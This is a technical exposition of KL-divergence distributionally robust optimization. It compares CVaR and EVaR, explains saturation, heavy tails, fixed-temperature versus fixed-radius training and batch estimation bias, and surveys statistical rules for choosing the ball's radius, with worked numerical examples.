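In finance, the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). It is also a DRO objective, which Gotoh and colleagues write as the largest expected loss over all distributions Q that give each example at most 1/α times its weight under P. Like many authors, they use α for what is 1 − α here. The adversary raises the weights of the worst examples to this cap until the total weight reaches 1, and gives the rest no weight.

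Under such a Q, the log of the ratio between the two weights is at most log(1/α) at every example, so its average under Q, which is the KL divergence, is also at most log(1/α). Every distribution that CVaR allows therefore lies in the KL ball of radius log(1/α). The worst case over that ball is the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) described earlier, which Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012, so EVaR is never lower than CVaR at the same level. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) adds that the ordinary value-at-risk, the loss that outcomes exceed with probability α, is never higher than CVaR.

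For the four losses, the two measures compare as follows.

| α | Radius log(1/α) | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1.94 | 2.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.288 | 2.33 | 2.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 0.25 | 1.386 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The gap arises because CVaR limits the log ratio at every example, while the KL ball limits only its average. At α = 0.5, the CVaR adversary puts half its weight on each of the two hardest examples. The KL adversary puts 0.79 on the hardest one, which is more than three times its original weight, while CVaR caps the increase at two times. The average log ratio stays within the radius because the KL adversary leaves 0.13 on the example with loss 2 and a little on the two easy ones.

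At mild settings, the two adversaries also respond to different parts of the loss distribution. Gotoh and colleagues show that when the cap is only just above one, the CVaR adversary responds to the gap between the mean and the smallest loss. It can only take weight from the easiest example and spread it evenly over the others, which is why CVaR rises so slowly at the top of the table. Even a slightly tilted KL adversary favours the hardest examples over moderately hard ones.

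### The effective number of examples

When P gives every example a weight of 1/n, the divergence has a simple relation to entropy:

KL(Q‖P) = log n − H(Q), where H(Q) = −Σ q·log q.

The quantity exp(H(Q)) is an effective number of examples, equal to k when Q spreads its weight evenly over k of them. For the four losses, the effective number is 3.0 at ρ = 0.277, 1.8 at ρ = 0.791 and 1.1 at ρ = 1.276. By the formula above, exp(H(Q)) = n·exp(−KL(Q‖P)), so it is at least n·exp(−ρ) within the ball. With 10,000 examples, this lower bound is about 9,000 at ρ = 0.1, 3,700 at ρ = 1 and 67 at ρ = 5.

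A high effective number does not prevent one example from dominating. Suppose one of the 10,000 examples has an enormous loss and the others all have the same ordinary loss. At ρ = 1, the adversary can put 15.5% of its weight on that example and spread the rest evenly. The effective number is still about 3,700, but the example has more than 1,500 times its original weight. Under CVaR with the matching α of 0.37, it could have at most 2.7 times its original weight.

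Statisticians who work with weighted samples often use a different effective number, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, because it determines how noisy a weighted average is. In this example it is only 41. It equals n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence, so a chi-square ball limits it directly and a KL ball limits it much less tightly. Anyone monitoring a KL adversary during training should therefore track the largest weight or the sum of the squared weights, as well as the entropy.

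### Saturation

Putting all the weight on one of the n examples gives a KL divergence of exactly log n from the empirical distribution, the maximum for any reweighting of the data. At ρ = log n the ball therefore contains every possible reweighting, and the DRO objective becomes the maximum loss over the observed examples. Each gradient step then uses only the example with the highest loss. The ball is saturated at this point, so increasing the radius further has no effect.

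If m examples tie for the highest loss, saturation comes at a smaller radius, log(n/m), because the adversary can reach the maximum by spreading its weight evenly over them. In the data set with 90 majority and 10 minority examples, all ten minority examples share the highest loss, so saturation comes at log 10 ≈ 2.3 instead of log 100 ≈ 4.6. More generally, saturation comes at log(1/α), the KL divergence needed to move all the weight onto the worst examples, where α is their combined share under P.

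Ties are unusual for smooth losses but usual when the loss counts errors. A classifier that gets 5% of examples wrong has a loss of 1 on those examples and 0 on the others, so its worst-case error reaches 100% at a radius of log 20 ≈ 3.0 nats. At that radius, every classifier with an error rate of 5% or more has the same worst-case error, so the objective has the same value for error rates of 6% and 60%.

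The adversary can nearly collapse onto one example before it saturates. For the four losses, it saturates at ρ = log 4 ≈ 1.39, but at ρ = 1.276 it already puts 98% of the weight on the hardest example. The relevant n may also be smaller than the size of the data set. If training computes the weights separately on batches of 32 examples, the adversary in each batch saturates at log 32 ≈ 3.5 or earlier, even if the full data set contains millions of examples.

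*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) shows saturation in an inventory experiment. It compared several robust methods for ordering stock of five products, where each unsold unit costs 3 and each unit of unmet demand costs 8. Demand came from a heavy-tailed distribution, and in some tests a tenth or a fifth of the days had a sudden surge. One method drew 50 plausible demand models from a Bayesian analysis and simulated 50 scenarios from each. It placed a separate KL ball around each set of scenarios and minimised the average of the 50 worst cases. The experiment used radii up to 25, but the method's results stopped changing beyond log 50 ≈ 3.91, so they were the same at radii of 5 and 10.

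A second Bayesian method also simulated 2,500 scenarios but put them all in one ball, which had a limit of log 2,500 ≈ 7.82. A KL ball around the 2,000 training observations had a limit of 7.60. Splitting the 2,500 scenarios into sets of 50 therefore halved the usable range of radii for the same problem. More than two-thirds of the range of radii that the researchers tried lay beyond all three methods' limits. The same radius can make one method moderately cautious while another considers only the worst example, so comparisons between methods need to account for log n.

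### Heavy-tailed losses

If P is a continuous distribution, there may be no largest loss and so no saturation. For a normally distributed loss, the worst case keeps growing in proportion to √ρ. For heavy-tailed losses, whose extreme values become rare only slowly, the worst case can be infinite at every positive radius.

To see why, let p be the probability under P that the loss exceeds some high level t. The adversary can raise this probability to s at a cost of at most about s·log(1/p), so a radius ρ pays for s = ρ/log(1/p). The tail then contributes at least

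s·t = ρ·t/log(1/p)

to the expected loss. What matters is how this behaves as t increases. If the tail shrinks exponentially, log(1/p) grows in proportion to t and the contribution stays bounded. If the tail shrinks more slowly than that, t grows faster than log(1/p), at least along some sequence of levels, and the contribution has no upper limit. This is the reason for Hu and Hong's condition that E_P[exp(s·ℓ)] must be finite for some s > 0.

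A loss that is always at least 1 and exceeds t with probability t⁻³ has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. At ρ = 0.01, the square-root formula gives a worst case of 1.62. But the adversary can add about 0.5 to the mean by moving weight to losses above a thousand, about 240 by moving it to losses above a million, and about 160,000 by moving it to losses above a billion. The true worst case is infinite, even though the radius is tiny and the mean and variance under P are finite.

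Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, proves that if the reference has a power-law tail, or another tail that shrinks more slowly than an exponential, a KL ball of any positive radius, however small, contains distributions with an infinite mean. The worst-case CVaR over the ball is then infinite at every level α.

Divergences that penalise large ratios Q/P more heavily can keep the worst case finite, but it still exceeds the tail risk under P. For a divergence that grows like the p-th power of Q/P, Deo shows that the logarithm of the worst-case tail risk approaches p/(p − 1) times the logarithm of the tail risk under P as α shrinks, provided the tail is not too heavy. For chi-square, p is 2, so the multiple is also 2. In the example with tail probability t⁻³, CVaR grows roughly like α^(−1/3) and the chi-square worst case roughly like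 α^(−2/3). At α = 0.001, these are factors of 10 and 100. For a normal distribution, the worst case is larger only by a constant factor of √2. Deo's remedy is to fit the tail of the reference distribution with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large observations, and to use a divergence that grows fast enough to exclude heavier tails.

In a finite data set, the worst case can't exceed the largest observed loss, so the problem appears instead as an estimate that keeps rising as data accumulate. With the same power-law loss, the largest of n observations is typically around n^(1/3), and the adversary can give it a weight of at least ρ/log n. With that weight and ρ = 0.1, the observation contributes about 0.14 to the worst case when n is a thousand, 0.7 when n is a million and nearly 5 when n is a billion, while the ordinary average settles near 1.5. Capping the loss at a fixed value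 stops the growth, but the worst case then depends on that value.

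## Fixing a penalty in place of a radius

A user can fix the radius ρ and let the losses determine the temperature τ, or fix τ and let them determine the adversary's KL divergence. Fixing τ avoids a search for τ at every training step and gives a smoother objective, so it is a common choice, including in some methods that use a neural network as the adversary. But the radius that a fixed τ corresponds to changes as the model learns.

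### Three training procedures

The simplest way to respect a radius is to solve for τ again at every step. With equal reference weights on n examples, the procedure is:

```
FIXED RADIUS: choose ρ
repeat:
    compute the losses ℓ_1, ..., ℓ_n
    k = number of examples tied for the largest loss
    if ρ ≥ log(n/k):
        q = equal weights on those k examples
    else:
        find τ by bisection so that KL(q‖P) = ρ,
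            where q_i = exp(ℓ_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/τ)
    θ ← θ − step · Σ_i q_i ∇ℓ_i(θ)
```

The first branch handles saturation, where no positive τ gives the required divergence. This includes a model with the same loss on every example, for which the divergence is zero at every temperature. Below saturation, exactly one positive τ gives the required divergence, as *RAD-TFM* (2026) proves for any finite set of examples.

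Fixing τ removes the search:

```
FIXED TEMPERATURE: choose τ
repeat:
    compute the losses ℓ_1, ..., ℓ_n
    q_i = exp(ℓ_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/τ)
    θ ← θ − step · Σ_i q_i ∇ℓ_i(θ)
```

Dual ascent is a compromise that keeps a target radius but adjusts τ only a little at each step:

```
DUAL ASCENT: choose ρ, a starting τ and a rate a
repeat:
    compute the losses ℓ_1, ..., ℓ_n
    q_i = exp(ℓ_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/τ)
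    θ ← θ − step · Σ_i q_i ∇ℓ_i(θ)
    τ ← τ · exp( a · (KL(q‖P) − ρ) )
```

If the adversary's distribution q diverges from P by more than ρ, τ rises and increases the penalty on divergence. If it diverges by less, τ falls. The direction of the update comes from the derivative of the dual function, ρ − KL(q‖P). *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) derives the same condition in terms of 1/τ for reinforcement learning, and notes that fixing the penalty also removes the term containing the radius. The name "dual ascent" comes from problems where the main player minimises. The adversary maximises, so its dual is a minimisation, and the steps on θ and τ both lower the same function.

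Dual ascent enforces the radius only on average, and with a delay. Suppose the four losses of 0, 1, 2 and 4 halve when τ = 1 and ρ = 0.791. The adversary's divergence drops to 0.277, and restoring it to ρ now requires a temperature of 0.5. With a = 0.1, the next update lowers τ by only 5%, and later updates are even smaller. If ρ lies beyond saturation, the divergence cannot reach it and τ shrinks towards zero, so the procedure needs a lower limit on τ.

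*To Cool or not to Cool* (2024) obtains such a limit by giving the adversary both a radius ρ and a base penalty τ₀. The dual problem is then a minimisation over τ ≥ τ₀, and the divergence can fall below ρ but never exceed it. With τ₀ = 1 and ρ = 0.277, the original four losses give τ = 2, and the radius is the binding limit. If the losses are a quarter as large, τ stops at its minimum of 1 and the divergence drops to 0.072.

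Given the same losses and the same τ, all three procedures produce the same weights and the same step on θ, and they differ only in which τ they use next. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a KL ball, assigns a temperature to its radius, and treats that temperature as independent of the model during the update, which it calls a "fixed-temperature approximation". The gradient is exact at any model for which the temperature is right for the radius, and the error grows as the losses move away from their values at that model.

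### When a penalised solution belongs to some ball

Training against the ball minimises τρ + τ·log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] over θ and τ together. If (θ*, τ*) is a global minimum and τ* is positive, then θ* also solves the penalised problem with τ fixed at τ*, since a better θ would lower the total. This holds even if the losses are not convex in θ.

The converse can fail. In *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002) prove both directions for decisions made over time, but to get from a penalty back to a radius they have to assume that the order in which the two players move doesn't affect the value of the game. This assumption usually holds when the loss is convex, but it isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

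A fixed penalty can select a model that no radius would select, as adding a third model to the earlier majority-minority example shows. Model A has losses of 0.1 on the majority and 2.0 on the minority, model B has 0.3 and 0.5, and model C has 0.21 and 1.2. If the minority's share rises to s, the expected losses are 0.1 + 1.9s for A, 0.3 + 0.2s for B and 0.21 + 0.99s for C. A is best up to s = 11.8% and B is best above it, so no radius selects C. But at a fixed τ of 5, the penalised losses are 0.326 for A, 0.320 for B and 0.318 for C, so the penalty selects C. The adversary's divergence at that solution is 0.0020, yet a ball of radius 0.0020 selects B.

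If the losses were convex and the parameters could be averaged, a model made of 45% A and 55% B would have losses of at most 0.21 and 1.175. It would do at least as well as C on both groups, so the penalty would never select C.

The penalty and radius problems correspond more closely at stationary points, where the gradient is zero. If training at a fixed τ stops at such a point, the adversary's weights are the same for the ball whose radius equals its current divergence, so the gradient of that ball's objective is also zero. However, the point may be a minimum of one objective and a saddle point of the other. For a deep network, it is therefore reasonable to report the divergence at the end of training as the radius the adversary reached, but not to conclude that the model is the best one for that radius.

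### How the implied radius drifts

The tilted weights depend on the losses only through ℓ/τ, so halving every loss has the same effect on them as doubling τ. For the four-loss example:

| Losses | KL(Q‖P) at τ = 1 | Weight on the hardest example | Largest share a ball of that radius can give a 10% group | τ that would keep KL at 0.791 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 8 | 1.276 | 0.979 | 78% | 2 |
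| 0, 1, 2, 4 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 62% | 1 |
| 0, 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.277 | 0.579 | 38% | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.072 | 0.409 | 23% | 0.25 |

With the penalty fixed, the adversary's KL divergence falls from 0.79 to 0.28 if the model improves so that every loss halves. If the losses double instead, it rises to 1.28, close to its limit of 1.39.

The implied radius depends on the spread of the losses. For small tilts the divergence is about variance/(2τ²), so cutting the losses' standard deviation to a tenth cuts the implied radius to a hundredth. The radius can both grow and shrink during training. An untrained classifier that gives every class about the same probability has nearly equal losses on all examples, so the adversary's distribution starts close to P. The spread grows as the model learns the easy examples and shrinks again if it later learns the hard ones.

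Robust training can itself cause the drift. At τ = 1.41, the adversary facing model A raises the minority's share from 10% to 30%, a divergence of 0.154. If training replaces A with B, whose group losses are much closer together, the same τ raises the minority's share only to 11.4%, a divergence of 0.001. This may be the desired behaviour, since there is less to correct. But someone who set τ at the start to prepare for a 30% minority is no longer training against that share.

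**A fixed τ is therefore not a fixed level of protection.** It does give a guarantee of a different form. By the variational formula, for every Q,

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ τ·log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] + τ·KL(Q‖P).

The expected loss can exceed the penalised loss by at most τ for each nat of shift, however large the shift. This bound can be loose far from the adversary's Q. For model B at τ = 1.41 and a shift of 0.154 nats, the bound is 0.54, while the true worst case over the ball of that radius is 0.36.

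The effect of a fixed τ also depends on the units of the loss. Summing the loss over the words of a 100-word text instead of averaging it multiplies the loss by 100, so τ must increase by the same factor to keep the weights unchanged. A radius needs no such adjustment, but late in training, when all the losses are tiny, a fixed-radius adversary still concentrates on the largest ones, even if the differences are mostly noise.

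### Estimating the weights from small batches

Both the normaliser E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] and the divergence are averages over the whole reference distribution. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) includes a comparison method that solves for the temperature that meets a given radius, and notes that computing these averages over all the training data at each step is infeasible with a large network. Training code therefore estimates them from batches, which causes several problems.

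The logarithm of a batch average is biased downward because the logarithm is concave. By Jensen's inequality, batch averages that are too high raise the result by less than equally large errors in the other direction lower it. Suppose 1% of examples have a loss of 5, the rest have a loss of 0, and τ = 1. The true penalised loss is log(0.99 + 0.01·e⁵) ≈ 0.91. In random batches of 64, 53% contain no example with a loss of 5 and give an estimate of 0. The average estimate over all batches is 0.65.

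For a batch of size m, the shortfall is roughly τ·χ²/(2m), where χ² is the chi-square divergence of the tilted distribution from P. In the example this gives 0.27, and the actual shortfall is 0.26. Solving for τ separately in each batch adds a further downward bias, because it picks the τ that gives the lowest bound for that batch. The two-multiplier form of the dual avoids the bias only if τ and μ stay fixed across batches. Choosing the best μ for each batch brings back the logarithm and its bias.

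Another remedy is a running normaliser, a moving average of the batch mean of exp(ℓ/τ). It is less noisy than a single batch's mean, but it lags behind the current model because its older terms come from earlier versions. If τ = 0.5 and every loss has fallen by 0.5 since the stored value was computed, that value is too large by a factor of e. The weights then add up to about 0.37 instead of 1, and the training step shrinks in proportion. Rising losses make the steps too large. A change in τ is worse, because averages of exp(ℓ/τ) at different temperatures do not measure the same quantity.

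One extreme example can also distort a running normaliser for many steps. With τ = 1, a batch of 64 and a moving average that gives 1% weight to each new batch, a single loss 10 units above the rest adds about 3.4 times the normaliser's ordinary value. The weights that follow are initially less than a quarter of what they should be, and the excess in the normaliser takes about 70 steps to halve.

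Normalising the weights within each batch of m examples avoids stale values, but the adversary's KL divergence then levels off at log m or below. For m = 64, the cap is 4.16 nats, and no example can get more than 64 times its usual weight.

For rare groups the limit is much tighter, because the adversary can't raise the weight of a group that is missing from the batch. A 1% group appears in only 47% of batches of 64, so its share of the weight, averaged over batches, can't exceed 47%. An adversary with access to all the data could reach that share at a KL divergence of about 1.5 nats. For a 0.1% group the maximum average share is 6%. The batch size must be about 300 for a 1% group to appear in 95% of batches.

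### How many samples the worst case needs

Some of this difficulty comes from the worst case itself, and no estimator can remove it. Suppose one example in 10,000 has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. At ρ = 1 the adversary can raise the share of bad examples to about 16%, so the true worst-case loss is about 0.16. A random sample of 1,000 examples contains none of the bad ones about 90% of the time, and the estimated worst case is then zero.

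Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, works out how many samples are enough for any reference distribution when losses lie between −B and B and the required precision is ε. For an ordinary average the answer is of order B²/ε². For the worst case over a KL ball, Li proves an upper bound of order

B²·exp(4ρB/ε)/ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors, and a lower bound that also grows exponentially in ρB/ε. The lower bound applies to every estimation method. Its proof compares a distribution in which a bad outcome never happens with one in which it is very rare. Small samples from the two usually look the same, but their worst cases differ by at least ε.

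The exponential arises because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the factor by which a rare outcome's probability is raised. Such an outcome can add ε to the worst-case loss if its original probability is larger than roughly exp(−ρB/ε), so the sample has to be large enough to contain outcomes this rare. The multipliers in the exponents of Li's two bounds differ by a factor of eight, so the bounds establish how the required sample size grows but are too far apart to give a usable number.

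Other divergences behave very differently, depending on whether the divergence added per unit of probability moved keeps growing as the target outcome becomes rarer. For chi-square it grows fast, and Li's bound on the sample size is of order B²/ε², as for an ordinary average, with constants that depend on the radius. For CVaR at level α, the bound is of order B²/(αε²). For total variation restricted to the support of P, and for balls defined by KL(P‖Q) with the same restriction, the added divergence per unit levels off, and no fixed sample size works for every reference distribution. If Q may also put weight outside the support of P, there is again a finite bound.

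These results concern a single fixed loss function and the least favourable reference distribution, so a particular data set may need far fewer samples. Li leaves open the case where a model is trained at the same time.

### Multiplier and constraint preferences

Since around 2000, economists have argued about whether to fix a penalty or a radius. Hansen and Sargent introduced both "constraint preferences" and "multiplier preferences". A decision maker with constraint preferences guards against every distribution in a KL ball, while one with multiplier preferences applies a fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence.

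Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) placed constraint and multiplier preferences inside a larger class called variational preferences. In terms of losses, a decision maker with these preferences evaluates an option by the largest value of E_Q[ℓ] − c(Q), where c(Q) is the adversary's penalty for choosing Q. Constraint preferences have a penalty of zero inside the ball and infinity outside it, and multiplier preferences have a penalty of τ·KL(Q‖P). Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, showed that Savage's sure-thing principle separates multiplier preferences from the rest of the class. Under this principle, if two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect which of them is better.

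The two objectives can therefore rank the same models differently. In an example with three equally likely groups, model F has losses of 1.3 and 1.3 on the first two, model G has 0 and 2, and both have x on the third. With ρ = 0.3, F has the lower worst-case loss at x = 1 (1.29 against 1.61), but G does at x = 10 (7.44 against 7.50). When x is large, the adversary uses most of the radius to upweight the third group and weights the other two almost equally. With a fixed τ, changing x can't change the order, because exp(x/τ) adds the same amount to both sums. F is better for every x at τ = 1, and G is better for every x at τ = 5.

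In machine learning, the third group could be a batch of mislabelled examples that no model can fit. Under a fixed radius, this batch changes how training trades off the other groups against each other. Under a fixed τ, the relative weights of any two other examples depend only on the difference between their losses, although the batch lowers both weights.

Hansen and Sargent defend the penalty by arguing that the two objectives still agree at a solution. Hansen and colleagues show that no single τ makes the two rankings agree everywhere, but that with a suitable τ the indifference curves, which join options of equal value, touch without crossing at the chosen option. The same market prices therefore support the same choice under both. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) also treats the two as observationally equivalent, while noting that they rank alternative plans differently.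 An economist can't tell from one equilibrium's data which kind of preferences people have, but the distinction matters for predicting how they would respond to a policy change.

QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, an online lecture with code, works through a small case. A consumer with logarithmic utility gets 3 units of consumption in one state and 1 in another, and the states are equally likely. A penalty of 2 and a radius of 0.036 produce the same worst-case probabilities, about 37% for the good state and 63% for the bad one. If the good state instead pays 9 units, the difference in utility between the states doubles. A fixed radius leaves the worst-case probabilities unchanged, but a fixed penalty lowers the good state's worst-case probability to 25% and raises the implied radius to 0.131.

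According to the lecture, constraint preferences also have a kink where both states pay the same. The adversary favours whichever state pays less, so the worst-case probabilities jump at that point. Multiplier preferences are smooth there. Training objectives differ in the same way. When group losses are nearly equal, a ball adds about √(2ρ) times their standard deviation to the average loss, while a penalty adds about their variance divided by 2τ. As the differences between groups shrink, the incentive to remove them therefore fades under a fixed penalty but persists under a fixed radius.

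In the lecture slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016), Hansen and Sargent say that the constraint problem is the one they really care about. Relative entropy is closely linked to how easily data can distinguish two models, which gives a way to pick a plausible radius, and it is natural to hold that radius fixed when comparing plans. The penalty has no such interpretation outside a particular problem, and the same value can imply very different radii in different problems. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) lets the penalty depend on the unknown parameter and needs a separate axiom to make it the same for all parameter values, which supports the point that a common penalty is an extra assumption.

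The penalty is still used mainly because the penalised problem is easier to solve, as Strzalecki also observes. In problems that unfold over time, a constrained decision maker has to track how much of the radius the adversary has left, while a penalised one doesn't. Hansen and Sargent's slides therefore use the penalty to find the solution for an intended radius by solving the problem for one value of τ, calculating the divergence of the resulting worst case, and trying another τ if the divergence doesn't match the radius. For a large neural network, each try would be a full training run, so the adjustments during training are attractive because they need less computation.

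## How the radius is chosen

The radius ρ must be chosen whether training fixes it directly or adjusts a penalty to reach it. If future data will come from the same population as the training data, statistical theory offers several rules for choosing ρ. These rules give different guarantees, and their radii for the same data set can differ by a factor of several hundred. If the population will change, the size of the change can't be estimated from the sample, so the choice of radius must rely on other information.

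The calculations below all use n = 1,000 observations in K = 100 categories and a 95% confidence level, so that the statistical rules can be compared.

### Covering the true distribution

The strictest rule is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution in 95% of samples. When the ball contains it, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the true expected loss for every model and every loss function at once, so the guarantee holds even though the model is chosen using the data.

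One version of this rule uses a large-sample limit, in which 2n·KL(P‖truth) follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, one for each share that can vary freely. The radius is therefore the 95th percentile of that distribution divided by 2n. With 99 degrees of freedom, the percentile is 123.2, which gives a radius of 0.062 nats. The percentile grows roughly in proportion to K, so splitting the data into finer categories enlarges the ball even if the extra detail is irrelevant to the loss.

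Another version, the method of types, needs no limit and holds at every n. A type is one possible set of category counts. The probability of observing a particular type is at most exp(−n·KL(type‖truth)), and there are at most (n + 1)^K types. The probability that KL(P‖truth) exceeds ρ is therefore at most (n + 1)^K·exp(−nρ). Setting this equal to 5% gives

ρ = [log 20 + K·log(n + 1)]/n ≈ 0.69 nats.

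Almost all of this comes from the number of types. Counting them exactly lowers the radius to about 0.33, which is still more than five times the chi-square radius.

In *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, Balsubramani (2026) checked both formulas against exact probabilities by going through every possible type for populations with three to five categories and samples of 10 to 80. The chi-square radius was slightly too small for the smallest samples. With four or five categories and n = 10, its ball contained the true distribution 92% of the time instead of 95%. By n = 80, its coverage was within one percent of the exact figure. The method-of-types radius was 2.5 to 5.5 times as large as necessary, with the excess growing with n, and its ball contained the true distribution at least 99.99% of the time. The exact radius depends on the true distribution, so it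 can't replace either formula when that distribution is unknown.

The same paper helps explain why full coverage needs such a large ball. A coverage radius has to allow for errors in every direction, whereas the expected loss of a given model changes along only one. The paper splits the negative logarithm of an unusual sample's probability into two parts: how far a typical observation drifts from the true distribution when the sample is unusual, and how dependent the observations become on one another. For equally likely categories, the drift is exactly zero because failures happen equally in all directions and cancel out on average. For a population with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, dependence made up 88% of the total at n = 10 and 99.9% at n = 80. Drift would dominate if coverage failed mainly because samples moved towards one particular wrong distribution.

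### Covering only the expected loss

A much smaller ball is enough if the aim is to bound the expected loss. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, showed this with a seller who orders 30 units and faces random demand. In each of 1,000 trials, Lam drew 30 observations of demand, computed the lowest and highest expected loss over a ball, and checked whether the true expected loss lay between them. With the full-coverage radius, the true loss lay within these bounds in 99.6% of trials when demand had five possible values and in essentially all trials when it had ten or more. Lam then replaced the chi-square percentile for K − 1 degrees of freedom with the percentile for one degree of freedom. Coverage fell to between 94% and 96%, close to the intended 95%, regardless of how many values demand could take.

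One degree of freedom is enough because there is only one unknown quantity, the expected loss. This follows from empirical likelihood, which the statistician Art Owen developed in the 1980s. For each candidate expected loss, the method finds the reweighting of the data that produces that loss with the smallest divergence from equal weights. At the true expected loss, 2n times that divergence approaches a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom, whose 95th percentile is 3.84. The radius is therefore 3.84/(2n), or 0.0019 nats in the running example.

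The small-radius formula from earlier leads to the same number. The worst-case loss is approximately the mean plus √(2ρ) standard deviations, so setting ρ = 3.84/(2n) gives the mean plus 1.96/√n standard deviations, which is the upper end of an ordinary 95% confidence interval. The advantage of using the ball to compute this bound is that the robust objective stays convex when the loss is convex, while the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation may not.

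With continuous data, this ball cannot contain the true distribution, yet the bound on the loss still works. In Lam's trials with continuous demand, coverage was 91.9% with 20 observations and 94.5% with 50. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* makes the general point, for Wasserstein balls, that the bound can work even if the ball does not contain the true distribution.

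That 2026 paper proves that the radius needed to bound the loss of the chosen decision is never larger than the radius needed to cover the distribution, because covering the distribution also bounds the loss. But the radius that bounds the loss is specific to its task, so a new loss function or set of models may need a different one.

Lam's radius of 0.0019 applies to a model fixed in advance. Training searches through many models and may select one whose loss is low in this sample only by chance. To get a bound that holds for all the models at once, Lam replaces 3.84 with the 95th percentile of the largest of many squared normal variables, one for each model. This percentile is smaller when the models' losses are more closely correlated. With 100 models whose losses are uncorrelated, the radius would rise from 0.0019 to about 0.006. With a million such models, it would rise to about 0.015,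 which is still only a quarter of the chi-square coverage radius. However, the theorem requires the set of models to be simple in a technical sense, and a large neural network may not meet that condition.

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, bound the lowest expected loss that any model in the set can achieve on the true distribution. A one-sided 95% bound needs a radius of 2.71/(2n), which is 0.00135 nats for n = 1,000. With few parameters and plenty of data, the trained model's true loss is close to this optimum, so the bound is informative about that loss too. With a large network, the trained model's loss can be substantially higher than the optimum, and the bound doesn't account for the difference. In simulations with a chi-square ball, the coverage of their two-sided intervals came very close to 95% at the largest sample sizes, which were 10,000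 for light-tailed data and 100,000 for heavy-tailed data.

These percentiles are approximations for large n, and their coverage is typically off by order 1/n. He and Lam (2021), in *Higher-Order Expansion and Bartlett Correctability of Distributionally Robust Optimization*, adjust the radius to reduce this error to order n^(−3/2). One simple correction works at every confidence level for balls defined by KL(P‖Q), but the correction for KL(Q‖P) must depend on the level.

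### Making underestimates exponentially rare

Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, start from the reported loss rather than a ball. Any method that estimates expected loss from data will sometimes underestimate it, which they call out-of-sample disappointment. The sample average does so about half the time, no matter how large the sample. They require the probability of disappointment to shrink at least as fast as exp(−rn) for every possible true distribution, and look for the method with the lowest reported losses that meets this requirement.

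Suppose a method estimates expected loss from n samples, and the probability that the true loss exceeds the estimate must fall at least as fast as roughly exp(−rn). The lowest estimate that meets this requirement is the worst-case expected loss over the ball KL(P‖Q) ≤ r, where P is the observed distribution. The requirement determines both the ball and its radius. The proof uses Sanov's theorem, by which data from a distribution Q look like P with probability of roughly exp(−n·KL(P‖Q)). If the true distribution lies in the ball, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the true loss. The estimate can therefore be too low only if the divergence exceeds r, which has a probability of at most about exp(−rn). If another method gives a lower estimate for some P, there is a distribution Q with KL(P‖Q) < r whose expected loss exceeds that estimate. Data from Q look like P with a probability that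 falls more slowly than exp(−rn), so the other method violates the requirement.

The result holds both for a model fixed in advance and for the model that minimises the worst case. It assumes a finite number of categories and independent observations. *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization* (Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn, 2020) extends it to other data-generating processes, where the shape of the best set depends on the process.

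Converting the rate into a confidence level is harder. Setting exp(−rn) = 0.05 gives r = log 20/1,000 ≈ 0.0030, but this ignores factors that grow more slowly than an exponential. The finite-sample guarantee that Van Parys and colleagues prove includes one such factor, (n + 1)^K, which raises the required radius back to the 0.69 given by the method of types. But for a single fixed model, 0.0030 is more cautious than necessary. It adds about 2.4 standard errors to the mean, so the true loss exceeds the bound in roughly 0.7% of samples rather than 5%.

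The optimality result also assumes that r stays fixed as n grows. The ball then never shrinks, so the bound stays about √(2r) standard deviations above the average while the probability of disappointment approaches zero. Keeping 95% confidence at every sample size is a different goal, and the theorem doesn't establish that this ball is the best way to achieve it.

### The radii compared, and the order of the arguments

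The last two columns of the table give the largest share that the adversary can assign, at each radius, to a group that makes up 10% of the data. There is one column for each order of the KL arguments.

| What the rule guarantees | Radius (nats) | Largest share, KL(Q‖P) ball | Largest share, KL(P‖Q) ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the best achievable loss | 0.00135 | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Two-sided interval for one model's expected loss | 0.0019 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
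| Exponential rate, ignoring slower factors | 0.0030 | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| Coverage of the true distribution, chi-square limit | 0.062 | 22% | 24% |
| Coverage of the true distribution, method of types | 0.69 | 58% | 66% |

Many of these results concern KL(P‖Q), with the data distribution first, whereas the training methods described so far use KL(Q‖P). The order makes little difference at small radii, where both divergences are close to half the chi-square divergence. The chi-square limit holds for either order, and Duchi and colleagues prove their result for a family of divergences that includes both. However, the method-of-types bound and the optimality theorem do not apply to KL(Q‖P).

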